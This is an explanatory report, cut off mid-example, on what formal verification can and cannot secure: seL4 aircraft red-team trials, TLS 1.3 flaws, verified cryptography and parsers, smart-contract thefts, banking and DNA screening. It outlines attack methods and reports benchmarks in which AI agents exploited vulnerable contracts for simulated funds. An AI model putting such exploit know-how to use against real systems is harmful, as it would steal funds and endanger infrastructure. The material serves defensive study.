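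In February 2017 the Little Bird flew from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard (DARPA's account mentions two pilots). Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They took over some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. By then the researchers had also added a verified monitor that kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even if other software misbehaved.

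DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON on 6 August 2021 and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced a week later that nobody had succeeded. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) present this in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* as evidence that the protection lasts, since it was the same quadcopter as in 2016.

### Putting a verified kernel under old software

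The developers compare their method to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. Engineers first put the old system, unchanged, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This adds no security, because an intruder who breaks into any part of the old system still controls all of it. The engineers then divide the system among several virtual machines, with as few connections between them as possible. They rewrite the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. Finally, they check whether the whole system has the security they want.

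Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of rewriting the Little Bird's communications, encryption and mission management software, while the camera and Wi-Fi stayed in Linux. The engineers had tools and support from the HACMS researchers, however, and Heiser says that most successful uses of seL4 so far have involved its creators or several of their former students. The kernel provides no file system, networking or device drivers, so developers have to build or adapt them. LionsOS, a newer system from Heiser's group, supplies some of these parts ready-made.

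A simplified version of the quadcopter's mission computer shows what the separation achieves:

```
ground station ... radio driver <-> gatekeeper <-> bus driver <-> flight computer

^

|

v
                              Linux (camera and Wi-Fi)
```

The gatekeeper here is a small encryption program that holds the secret key and forwards a command to the flight computer only if the command comes from the ground station. Each arrow is a message channel, and seL4 allows no other connections between the components.

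An intruder who gains administrator rights in Linux can read and change every file there, switch off the camera, replace the Linux kernel and misuse the Wi-Fi. These rights exist only within Linux, so they give no authority over seL4. If the intruder tries to read the key directly, the processor looks up the address in tables that only seL4 can change, finds no entry for the gatekeeper's memory and blocks the attempt. No series of requests to seL4 will create such an entry, because Linux can't gain authority that the policy doesn't give it.

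The intruder also has no channel to the bus driver, so any forged command to the flight computer has to go through the gatekeeper. Under the integrity theorem, the only things Linux can do directly to the gatekeeper are put data in its message buffer and wake it up. What happens next depends on the gatekeeper's own code. If that code mistakes a forged command for a real one, the intruder can fly the aircraft without violating any theorem about seL4. The HACMS team wrote the equivalent code for the Little Bird in Ivory, a language that guarantees the code won't crash or corrupt memory but not that it will make the right decisions.

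The intruder can also send false camera data through the permitted channel. The Little Bird's mission software checked the data it received, but a plausible false picture might pass. Two other attacks are possible if the assumptions behind the proofs don't hold. A camera or Wi-Fi chip with direct access to memory could bypass the kernel if the engineers had not restricted it properly. Linux also shares a processor with the gatekeeper, so a timing side channel might expose parts of the key.

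### How much the trials prove

The trials test the parts of the system that the proofs leave out. If the integrity theorem is true and its assumptions hold, another six weeks of hacking does not strengthen its guarantee. But the red team could have found a badly chosen permission, a mistake in the gatekeeper or a device that bypassed the restrictions. The team had the source code and a foothold inside the aircraft, which made the test much harder to pass than most security reviews. The team's failure is good evidence that this particular design could not easily be breached.

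The evidence that the proofs themselves stopped the attackers is weaker, because the researchers changed many things at once. The original quadcopter had no real security, so checking who sent commands would have stopped the first attack without formal verification. Nobody gave the red team a version with the same design but an ordinary microkernel, and such a version might also have survived six weeks. Most of the people who reported the results had funded or built the system, although the hackers were independent professionals.

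Human hackers with six weeks are also a poor substitute for a capable AI agent, which could run many copies of itself for months. The DEF CON challenge adds little evidence, since it lasted at most a few days. The crash flaw repaired in July 2026 was in the kernel throughout these trials. Attackers could not have used it against the HACMS aircraft, because CAmkES withholds the permissions it requires, but it shows that serious flaws outside the proofs can go unnoticed for many years.

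The red team was also required to take over or disrupt an aircraft remotely, or break out of Linux, without tampering with the hardware. Jamming the radio didn't count, although it could have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to ground the aircraft. One who wanted to spy could have settled for access to the camera.

An aircraft is an unusually good candidate for this approach. Its most important security requirement is that only authorised commands reach the flight computer, and engineers can enforce that with one narrow channel and a small program to guard it. Banks and hospital networks depend on many large trusted programs, and the connections between those programs change while the system is running. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that either condition reduces the benefits of the approach.

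## Can network connections and encryption be verified?

seL4 can protect a gatekeeper program from its neighbours, but the gatekeeper still has to judge the messages it receives, and many of those cross networks that attackers can reach. Suppose a water company's control room sends a three-byte command to a pumping station over the internet:

```
01  03  28     (set speed, pump 3, 40%)
```

The bytes are hexadecimal, so 28 means 40. Anyone who controls a router on the route can read, alter, repeat or block the command, or send a different one. To prevent all of these except blocking, the company relies on a protocol, the rules by which two computers identify each other and agree on secret keys. It also needs cryptographic code to do the calculations, and a parser to turn the arriving bytes into a pump number and a speed. It may add a firewall, which discards unwanted traffic before it reaches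 the station. Each of these needs its own proof, because the encryption code can leak the key even if the protocol is perfect, and a malformed message can crash the parser even if both are.

### The protocol

The TLS protocol protects most web traffic. Its designers had repeatedly patched earlier versions in response to attacks, so they asked researchers to analyse version 1.3 before releasing it.

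Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled the tenth draft of the protocol in a tool called Tamarin. This kind of model assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and that the attacker can intercept, change and send any message over any number of simultaneous connections. They proved that the draft kept its keys secret and correctly identified the parties. They then added to the model a planned feature that let a server ask for a client's identity later in the connection, and found an attack.

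In the water company's case, the attack would begin when the control room connects to a supplier's server that an attacker secretly controls. The attacker also connects to the pumping station. Each pair of computers saves a shared key for resuming its connection later. When the control room resumes its connection, the attacker resumes the one to the station and copies the random numbers across, so that the two opening exchanges match. The attacker then sends the station a command that requires proof of identity. The attacker forwards the station's request for a signature to the control room, which signs a summary of its own opening exchange. That summary omits the "Finished" messages, the only ones that differ between the two connections, so the station accepts the signature and treats the attacker as the control room.

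In the eleventh draft, the client's signature also covered the Finished messages. Somebody had already suggested this change, but the designers hadn't known that security depended on it.

Tamarin can't detect weaknesses in the encryption itself, because it assumes that encryption is perfect. *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, by Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi, therefore analyses the eighteenth draft of TLS 1.3 with a second tool, CryptoVerif. In CryptoVerif, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can run any efficient program, including one that guesses keys. The resulting proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve.

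One such problem comes from the way the two sides agree on a key. As a toy example, let both use the number 5 and keep only remainders after division by 23. The control room secretly picks 6 and sends 5^6, which leaves 8. The station secretly picks 15 and sends 5^15, which leaves 19. The control room computes 19^6, the station computes 8^15, and both get 2, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to solve this problem:

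```
given g, g^a and g^b, find g^(ab)
```

An attacker could easily try every exponent with numbers this small, but real connections use groups of numbers far too large for that. The proof assumes that the problem stays hard even for an attacker who can check whether a proposed answer is right. It also assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find two messages with the same hash (a short fingerprint of a message).

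Nobody has proved that any of this is impossible. A large enough quantum computer could find g^(ab), and so could an AI that discovered a fast method. Neither would contradict the theorem about TLS. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for the buffer routine, which doesn't depend on any problem being hard.

The CryptoVerif proof also has gaps. It covers only TLS 1.3, although servers often support older versions, and it doesn't cover attempts to trick the two sides into using a weaker mode. Bhargavan and colleagues checked TLS 1.3 combined with TLS 1.2 only in the simpler kind of model. They split the CryptoVerif proof into three parts and joined them by hand.

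They also found that one feature lacks the protection against replay that the rest of the protocol has. To save time, a returning client can send data in its first message, and an attacker can record that message and deliver it again. If it contained "raise pump 3 by 10 points", five deliveries would raise the speed by 50 points. The draft advised applications to use this feature only for data that is harmless to repeat. Even "set pump 3 to 40%", which seems harmless to repeat, could undo an operator's later change if a copy arrived late.

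*Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) reports that researchers found another attack shortly after the final standard came out, in which a computer misidentifies the party it is connected to. It also identifies similar attacks on a mode that earlier work had analysed less thoroughly, which uses bare keys instead of certificates. The early proofs were useful because they exposed a serious flaw while it was still easy to fix, but they covered only the modes and goals that researchers had modelled.

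### The cryptographic code

A protocol proof assumes that the code for encryption, signatures and hashing follows the published standards. HACL\*, a library written in a language designed for proofs, was an early attempt to guarantee this. Its developers proved memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence. Secret independence means that the sequence of operations and memory accesses doesn't depend on secret data, which rules out many timing leaks. Chromium's copy of Python uses HACL\* for its standard hashing functions.

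Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, list several other libraries with verified code that people use every day:

| Library | Languages and tools behind the proofs | Some of its users |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | F\* | Firefox, WireGuard, Python |
| libcrux | hax | Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH |
| AWS-LC | HOL Light, Isabelle, SAW, CBMC | many Amazon services |
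| Formosa | Jasmin | Signal, PQShield |
| SymCrypt | Aeneas, Lean | Windows, Azure Linux |

These products also contain a lot of unverified cryptography. Most of Microsoft's SymCrypt library is still ordinary C and assembly code. Ho and colleagues verified the parts that Microsoft has rewritten in Rust, including the SHA-3 hash function and ML-KEM, a newer key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. They also wrote and verified experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute.

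Earlier projects mostly generated code from their proofs, and engineers were reluctant to maintain the result. Ho and colleagues instead start from Rust code that programmers have written for speed. Rust limits which parts of a program can change a piece of memory at any moment, so a tool called Aeneas can translate most of the code into mathematical functions without pointers. AI agents then write most of the proofs, and people check the specifications. These are fairly short, with 2,827 lines of core definitions for 16,680 lines of Rust.

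One bug they found was in a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. A short function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they don't. It combines all the differences into one number d, which is zero only if the lists are identical, and then computes:

```
lowest 8 bits of ((d − 1) >> 8)
```

The symbol `>> 8` means "drop the last 8 bits". If d is 0, the subtraction d − 1 wraps round to a 32-bit number of all ones, and the function correctly returns 255. It also correctly returns 0 for every d from 1 to 256. But if d is 300, d − 1 is 299, and dropping 8 bits leaves 1 instead of 0. The program could then return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the message. Dropping 16 bits fixes the error, because d − 1 always fits in 16 bits when the lists differ.

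Testing and auditing also found such errors. Microsoft's engineers independently found a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code by comparing its output with another implementation's, and outside auditors found a faulty check in ML-KEM. A completed proof has the advantage of ruling out any other departures from the specification in the code it covers.

For SymCrypt, that guarantee doesn't cover timing. The Rust code follows a style meant to keep running time independent of secrets, but Microsoft checks this with fuzzing and other analysis of the compiled program, not proofs. The theorems would therefore still hold if the compiler introduced a delay that depended on the pumping station's key. They also rely on the Rust compiler, Aeneas and hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions.

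Slowness is no longer a general objection to verified cryptographic code. The verified ML-KEM code performs its two most frequent operations 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as SymCrypt's C version, though the experimental SHA-2 code is up to 40% slower than the C version.

### The parser

TLS has to read the opening messages of a connection before it knows who sent them, so an attacker with no key at all can send malformed ones. The station must then parse the command inside the encrypted message. With EverParse, a tool developed at Microsoft, a programmer describes the permitted format instead of writing the parser by hand. For the pumping station it might be:

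```
command : 1 (set speed)
pump    : 1 to 4
speed   : 0 to 100
```

EverParse generates C code and a proof that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages described. For many formats it also proves that parsing a message and writing it out again gives the original bytes:

```
if parse(b) = v, then serialize(v) = b
```

Two different byte strings therefore can't have the same meaning. If b and c both parse to v, each must equal serialize(v), so b = c. An attacker can't disguise a forbidden command by encoding it differently.

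Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, its software for running many customers' virtual machines on one computer. A malicious customer could try to take over the host by sending it a malformed packet. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi, 2022) reports replacing handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message. According to slides from a meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, EverParse code now validates every network packet passing through Hyper-V on Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's cloud. The tool generated 30,000 lines of C from 6,000 lines of description, and checking the proofs took 82 seconds.

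Writing the descriptions took much longer. *3DGen* (2024) reports that engineers spent 18 months working out and specifying the formats, some of which existed only as informal documents and old code. Someone still has to audit the descriptions. If the pumping station's engineer writes "0 to 255" for the speed, EverParse will produce a parser that provably matches that description and accepts 180%.

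### Joining the proofs

A gap can remain between a verified protocol and verified functions. The protocol model might require a signature check, and the signature function might be flawless, but the program could still fail to call it. *miTLS* describes an early attempt to close this gap with a working implementation of TLS and a security proof that covers its low-level details. miTLS never displaced OpenSSL, but the work exposed weaknesses in the TLS 1.2 standard and in other implementations. For TLS 1.3, Project Everest's *Implementing and Proving the TLS 1.3 Record Layer* reports a verified version of the part that encrypts data once the two sides have agreed on keys. Proofs for the rest were still in progress.

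Signal Shot is a newer attempt to use Lean to verify both the protocol of the messaging app Signal and the Rust code that implements it. The Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean developers launched it with Signal in April 2026. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes the stages. Volunteers and researchers first prove that the abstract protocols are secure and, in parallel, that individual functions are correct. They then have to connect the two, and finally verify how the app manages whole conversations and combines its protocols.

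Signal was a sensible choice because some of the work already existed. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Signal's engineers used formal models while designing a new method of renewing keys. They updated the models as the design changed, and the proofs now run automatically whenever the code changes. But the code proofs cover only the core of the new method and mainly show that it won't crash. Bhargavan judged verification of the full codebase to be "still some distance away".

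Program size is one obstacle. Lean's developers found that the usual way of turning code into statements to prove slowed down disproportionately as programs grew. They built a faster framework, which they consider necessary for anything as large as Signal, but in June 2026 they still called Signal Shot a moonshot. Until a project like this succeeds, a water company can buy verified parts for its connection but has to trust the unverified code that joins them.

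### A firewall in place of a wire

The verified firewall that davidad proposed to ARIA in 2025 would need several of these parts. The aim was to make an internet connection about as hard to attack as a dedicated wire. ARIA's interview with davidad gives no specification, but a reasonable one for the pumping station would be that a message reaches the controller only if:

- the device at the control room sent it
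- nobody has altered it on the way
- it has not arrived before
- it has a permitted format.

A small device at each end could enforce this. An attacker elsewhere on the internet then couldn't forge a command or send the controller a malformed packet. In one respect this would be better than a wire, because a wire carries any data that anyone puts on it.

The attacker could still stop messages from arriving by flooding the connection or disabling a router. No proof about the firewall can prevent that, so the station needs a safe way to run by itself when it loses contact with the control room. The firewall would also let through every well-formed message from the device at the other end, even if the attacker had caused that device to send it.

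A stricter filter can also check whether a request is authorised. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) puts the access policy into the format description that EverParse receives, so that only authorised requests parse. The water company could use this method to let a trainee's account set speeds only between 20% and 60%. The proof would then cover the rule as well as the format, although a person would still have to choose the right rule.

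By early December 2026, ARIA had not announced a verified firewall. Its May 2026 thesis doesn't mention one, though ARIA lists water and wastewater operations among the possible uses of its tools. The £20 million call, whose winners ARIA had not yet named, could still produce a verified firewall. Under it, teams will build verified security components in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks each one. The closest demonstration so far may be DARPA's quadcopter, where verified software checked each radio command before it could affect the flight. A firewall for a pumping station would be a similar program with a different list of permitted messages.

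### A valid command

Now suppose that all of this exists and works. An intruder tricks an engineer into revealing a password, logs in to the control room and sends:

```
01  03  00     (set speed, pump 3, 0%)
```

The intruder does the same for the other three pumps. The control room's computer encrypts each command with the right key. The firewall correctly identifies the sender, and the parser finds a speed between 0 and 100. The pumps stop, and the water starts to rise.

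The proofs all still hold. Bhargavan and colleagues state the goals of TLS only for honest parties whose long-term keys the attacker doesn't know. This intruder doesn't need to know the keys, because a legitimate computer is using them on the intruder's behalf. Forbidding a speed of zero wouldn't solve the problem, since engineers have to stop pumps for repairs or when a tank is full. Whether it is safe to stop pump 3 depends on the water level, the valves and the other pumps, and the message contains none of that information.

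## Can verification protect money held by software?

A thief with a stolen password can order a valid payment as easily as a valid pump command. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement with no bank in charge. They make it unusually easy to see which thefts a proof can stop. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the assets in smart contracts at more than $100 billion.

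These contracts are a hard test for any defence. Their code is usually public, so attackers can study it for as long as they like. A successful attacker gets the money at once, without having to negotiate a ransom or sell data. Victims often can't reverse the theft. Some companies that issue digital dollars can freeze stolen ones, but thieves quickly swap them for currencies that nobody can freeze. White reports in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that issuers froze only $318,000 of the $387.5 million stolen from Bitget in September 2026.

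In one respect, though, contracts are easier to verify than most software. Every computer on the Ethereum network has to get the same result from the same transaction, so Ethereum's designers had to define exactly what each instruction does. A proof can start from that definition.

### A token and a false price

A token is a currency that a contract tracks in a table of balances. This routine moves tokens between accounts:

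```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    require caller = from
    require balance[from] ≥ amount
    balance[from] := balance[from] − amount
    balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
```

People who verify contracts often begin with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every operation keeps true. Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues, in *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, a workshop for Ethereum developers, used the example that deposits never exceed the contract's balance. For a token, the natural invariant is:

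```
sum of all balances = total supply
```

Suppose this holds before a transfer. If `from` and `to` are different accounts, one balance falls by the amount and the other rises by it, so the sum stays the same. If they are the same account, the routine subtracts the amount and then adds it back. Neither calculation can wrap round, because the second check stops the subtraction from going below zero, and the receiver ends up with at most what the two accounts held together, which can't exceed the supply.

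Considering transfers from an account to itself catches a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer reads both balances first and then writes both new values. When `from` and `to` are the same, the second write overwrites the first, so someone with 100 tokens can send 100 to their own account and end up with 200. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck on this case.

The invariant alone doesn't prevent theft. Without the first check, anyone could move anyone else's tokens and the sum would never change. A second theorem must therefore show that an account's balance falls only when its owner authorises the transfer.

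Now suppose that both theorems hold, and that another contract lends digital dollars to people who deposit tokens. It gets the token's price from a price feed, a service that reports market prices to the blockchain. Its developers have proved that it always obeys this rule:

```
loan ≤ ½ × reported price × tokens deposited
```

A thief deposits 1,000 tokens worth $1 each and gets the price feed to report $10,000 each. The contract values the deposit at $10 million and lends $5 million. The thief keeps the loan and abandons the tokens. No proved property has failed, because the balances still add up, the thief moved only their own tokens, and the loan was within the limit at the reported price.

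Hydration, a blockchain with a lending service, suffered a similar theft in December 2026. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* reports that the attacker forged a price update that made a small deposit appear to be worth billions, then borrowed against it. If the software accepted the forgery because it didn't properly check the update's origin, proving that check correct could have prevented the theft. If the update had passed a correct check, the developers would have needed a different rule. For example, they could have proved that the contract never lends when a price has moved more than 20% in an hour. Such a rule limits the damage, but it also blocks honest borrowers after a genuine price jump, and it can't establish that any price is true.

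### AI agents that rob contracts

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured how well AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, leaving out thefts that depended on stolen keys or deceived people. Each agent received a contract's code, a private copy of the blockchain on which to simulate the theft, and an hour to write a program that made a profit.

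Ten models, given eight attempts per contract, exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data ended. Three models together took up to $4.6 million from 19 of these contracts (56%), and two contracts accounted for 92% of that money. The sums had no meaningful correlation with code complexity and depended mainly on how much each contract held.

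Those contracts were all known to be vulnerable. A harder test used 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and two models each found two new flaws. In one contract, the programmer had forgotten to make a function for estimating rewards read-only, so every call gave the caller extra tokens. The other contract let anyone collect certain fees if the token's creator hadn't named a recipient. A thief exploited that flaw four days after the models found it. Trying to prove fairly simple theorems, such as that asking for an estimate never changes a balance, would have exposed both flaws.

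Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, and the two flaws were worth $3,694, which left a profit of $218. But costs were falling fast. The amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models.

Tests in early 2026 gave conflicting results on how well AI agents can steal money from contracts. On EVMbench, a test that OpenAI built from flaws found in audits, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining contracts, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, then tried five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. None completed a theft, although the best at detection found 65% of the flaws. The agents may have remembered some of EVMbench's older contracts, but the new test was also harder, because they had to fetch data from the blockchain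 and prepare the funds for an attack without hints. OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of EVMbench's "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice. OpenZeppelin audits contracts and Zhou works for a blockchain security company, so both have a commercial interest in the limits of automated auditing.

Newer models soon did much better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had robbed all 12 contracts in an updated version of Anthropic's test, taking $35 million. All 12 thefts came to light after the models' training data ended. The researchers estimated that the amount recent Claude models took was doubling every 0.7 months. That rate can't last, because within a year it would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion, far more than all smart contracts hold. Still, the result makes it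 unsafe to rely on the failures Peng and colleagues saw two months earlier.

AI is worse at repairing contracts than at exploiting them. In *CyberChainBench*, a test built from 541 real incidents, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the best agents scored 43.7% on exploiting flaws but only 23.4% on patching them. OpenAI saw a similar gap and suggested that attacking agents do better because they have an explicit goal and can keep trying until the money is gone. A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. A formal specification could give the repairing agent an explicit goal too.

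### Which thefts would a proof have stopped?

In November 2025, a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers. Suppose, in a simplified example, that a purchase should cost 1.9 units, but the exchange's software charges whole units and rounds down to 1. The exchange loses only a fraction of the smallest unit of currency, but a program can repeat the trade millions of times. Trying to prove that no trade leaves the exchange poorer would have revealed the error, while proving only that the balances add up would not.

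Chainflip, a service for swapping currencies between blockchains, lost $12 million in November 2026. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the thief's transaction carried a signature made with Chainflip's key. Chainflip splits this key among 150 operators, requires 100 of them to sign and replaces it every three days. Even a bug-free contract would have accepted the signature. A proof about the software that splits and stores the key might have helped, but only if the key leaked through a flaw in that software.

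The largest theft of 2025 relied on deceiving staff. In February, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page on which its staff approved transfers. The staff saw a routine transfer, but they were signing an instruction that handed control of the wallet to the thieves. The contract carried out the instruction because its authorised signers had approved it. A proof could have helped only if it covered both the device that displayed the transaction and the contract that executed it.

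Thefts that bypass a contract's code can exceed all other losses. The security company CertiK counted $268.2 million of crypto losses in November, of which $207.6 million, or 77%, came from eleven wallet breaches (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). Flawless contracts would have prevented at most about $61 million of the losses. The proportion would be very different in a month with a theft like Balancer's.

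### Buterin's secure core

Buterin's May 2026 essay makes the d/acc case for using proof to protect money. (Kumar's *AI + Formal Verification* gives the essay's original title as *A shallow dive into formal verification*.) Buterin expects AI to produce a great deal of careless code, which he thinks will often be acceptable in the sandboxed programs around the secure core. In his view, developers would use AI to make the core more reliable instead of adding features, and might even shrink it. He expects the core to include operating-system kernels, Ethereum itself, some hardware and the systems behind internet-connected devices.

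Proof is most useful where the goal is much simpler than the code. One of Buterin's examples is evm-asm, a project to write the whole Ethereum Virtual Machine, the simulated computer that runs contracts, in a processor's own instructions. Ethereum works with 256-bit numbers, while the processor handles 64 bits at a time. To add two numbers, evm-asm splits each into four pieces and carries between them, which takes 30 instructions. One wrong carry could corrupt a balance. But the specification fits on a line:

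```
result = (a + b) mod 2^256
```

The project aims to prove that the fast version always behaves like a slower, readable version written in Lean, so that people would only need to review the readable one. Buterin concedes that ten versions could all be provably equivalent and share the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

Arklib is a project to verify STARKs, which let one computer convince others that it has run a program correctly, so that they don't have to repeat the work. A flaw could let a thief convince the network of a payment that never happened, perhaps without anyone being able to tell when it began. The code is very complex, but the main theorem is short:

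```
if the checker accepts the claim that program P turns x into y,
then P(x) = y, or someone has broken the hash function
```

On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, a mathematical curve used in many cryptographic proofs, was no longer safe. Tornado Cash, a service that hides who sent a payment, uses BN254 to check that a person withdrawing money has made a deposit. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that one forged proof might be enough to empty the service, which held about $491 million. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the foundation advised users to withdraw their money. Even fully verified code would have left users exposed, because a forged proof would pass the check that the code is supposed to perform.

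### Outspending the attacker

Buterin calls AI bug-finding a severe but temporary problem, and expects defenders to end up better off than before. He argues that software contains a finite number of flaws, that better languages, testing and sandboxing had been reducing them for decades, and that AI-written proofs would speed this up. He points out that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used AI to find flaws in its own software and reached the same conclusion without mentioning formal verification.

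He was replying to people who believe that security has become a spending contest, in which defenders must spend more than attackers on AI computation to find flaws. The costs Xiao and colleagues measured make this plausible. Suppose a contract holds $10 million and an attacker sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of robbing it. The attacker could spend $10,000 and expect to break even. At $1.22 a run, that buys about 8,200 attempts. The defenders would have to find every flaw those attempts might expose, and search again whenever a better model came out.

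A proof changes this calculation because its cost depends on the code and the theorem, not on how much money the contract holds or how many attempts the attacker can afford. A short contract that holds a lot of money is therefore an excellent candidate for verification. If nobody can alter the contract, the proof never needs updating either. But defenders may still have to outspend attackers on everything the proof doesn't cover, such as the price feed, the web page and the storage of keys.

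Buterin's forecast is more convincing for new contracts than for old ones. Developers can attempt a proof before they accept any deposits, so attackers never see the flaws it exposes. For a vulnerable contract that nobody can change, finding the flaw before attackers do helps only if the owners can move their money in time.

### Banks and payment systems

A bank's ledger should satisfy much the same invariant as a token, because every payment takes from one account what it adds to another. Proving this about a real bank would be far harder. Many banks still keep their accounts with decades-old COBOL programs. COBOL has an international standard, but the standard is written in prose, and compilers apply it differently. For example, when a program stores 12345 in a four-digit binary field, IBM's compiler keeps either 2345 or 12345, depending on a setting. COBOL has no single agreed mathematical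 definition from which a proof could start, unlike Ethereum's instructions.

A team could work from the compiled program instead, since processor instructions are more precisely defined. The team would still have to find out what the program is meant to do. The code may be the only complete record of how the bank rounds interest or charges fees, and a specification copied from the code would include its mistakes.

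AI could write a formal model of the old program, but the model might be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to model the protocol of Etcd, a data store. Claude's model passed every check, but it was very close to one from the original research paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. An AI might similarly model how banks usually work instead of how the given bank's software works. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, suggest running the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This takes little effort and catches some of the errors.

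Banks also have less need than smart contracts for formal proof that their software prevents theft, because they can delay a suspicious payment, freeze an account or refund a disputed card purchase. Two banks also keep separate records of a payment between them, so a corrupted balance on one side is likely to show up when they compare records. These safeguards work less well for large transfers between banks, which are often final. In 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's credentials to request almost $1 billion from its account in New York. Most of the requests failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines and most of it disappeared. The requests carried valid credentials, so verified messaging software would have delivered them. Refunds also don't help if an attacker only wants to stop payments, which could quickly leave people unable to buy food or fuel.

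No major bank appears to have published a proof of its main ledger, and the verified parts of conventional finance are smaller. Banking websites and apps can use the verified encryption code that also protects other internet traffic. In the 1990s, the developers of Mondex, a smart card that stored electronic cash, proved by hand that no series of transfers could create money, even if someone pulled out a card halfway through, and that the system accounted for any money lost in an interrupted transfer. Several research groups later checked versions of the proof by computer. Mondex never became popular, but its main theorem was very close to the token's invariant.

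David Basin, Ralf Sasse and Jorge Toro-Pozo modelled the rules by which bank cards and shop terminals communicate, using Tamarin, the tool that exposed the flaw in the draft of TLS 1.3. In 2021 they reported that a thief could use a stolen Visa card for expensive contactless purchases without knowing the PIN. The thief relayed the card's messages through two phones and changed an unprotected field, so that the terminal treated the customer as already identified on a phone. The researchers confirmed the attack with their own cards in real shops, then proposed changes to the rules and proved that these would prevent it.

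## What can verification do against biological threats?

Formal verification can only help against a biological attack before it happens, by making dangerous pathogens harder to obtain. The researchers who found the flaw in Visa's contactless payments could change the rules and prove that the new ones were safe, but nobody can rewrite the human body to meet a specification.

The most promising time to do this is when someone buys synthetic DNA. DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T, and researchers routinely order it from companies by sending the sequence they want. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a field guide from the American think tank IFP, reports that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or its chemical relative RNA.

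A supplier can use screening software to compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff follow up any match, and also check who the customer is and why they want the sequence. Many customers have a good reason, such as vaccine developers, who often need parts of the virus they are working on.

### What a proof could cover

Much of this process is ordinary software, so the methods that worked for TLS and seL4 could apply to it. The exception is judging whether a sequence is dangerous, which the whole process depends on.

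| Goal | Can anyone state it precisely enough to prove? | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and screening servers can identify each other | yes | stolen keys |
| The servers never learn what the customer ordered | yes | a supplier that leaks the order |
| The hazard list stays secret | yes, apart from what each answer reveals | a leak by the people who compile it |
| Nobody can forge a record that screening took place | yes | a supplier that screens one sequence and makes another |
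| A synthesiser makes only approved sequences | yes | an owner who tampers with the hardware |
| The system refuses every dangerous order | no | |

The synthesiser in the fifth row could be a benchtop machine, which makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. Its specification might be:

```
if the machine makes sequence x,
then an approved screening service has signed a permit for x
```

This rule is much like the one that a pump controller accepts commands only from the control room, and a small verified program could enforce it too. But unlike a water company, which wants its firewall to work, someone who buys a synthesiser to make a pathogen wants the check to fail and has unsupervised physical access to the machine. DARPA excluded attacks that need physical access from its aircraft trials, and a proof about the synthesiser's software would have to exclude them too.

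### How SecureDNA keeps orders secret

An international group of biologists and cryptographers launched SecureDNA in late 2022 to screen DNA orders. The system compares orders with a list of hazards without revealing either. Suppliers are reluctant to show customers' orders to an outside service because the orders may contain trade secrets. The list is also confidential, because a few entries may be newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known.

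The supplier's software turns the sequence into a number h. It chooses a random number b and sends h^b to a keyserver, a computer that holds a secret number k. The keyserver raises this to the power k and returns the result. The supplier's software then removes b, which leaves h^k. A separate database contains the hazard list in the same scrambled form, so it can check h^k for a match and return yes or no.

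As with the TLS example, small numbers and remainders after division by 23 show how this works. Let h = 3, b = 4 and k = 5:

```
supplier sends      3^4   → 12
keyserver returns   12^5  → 18
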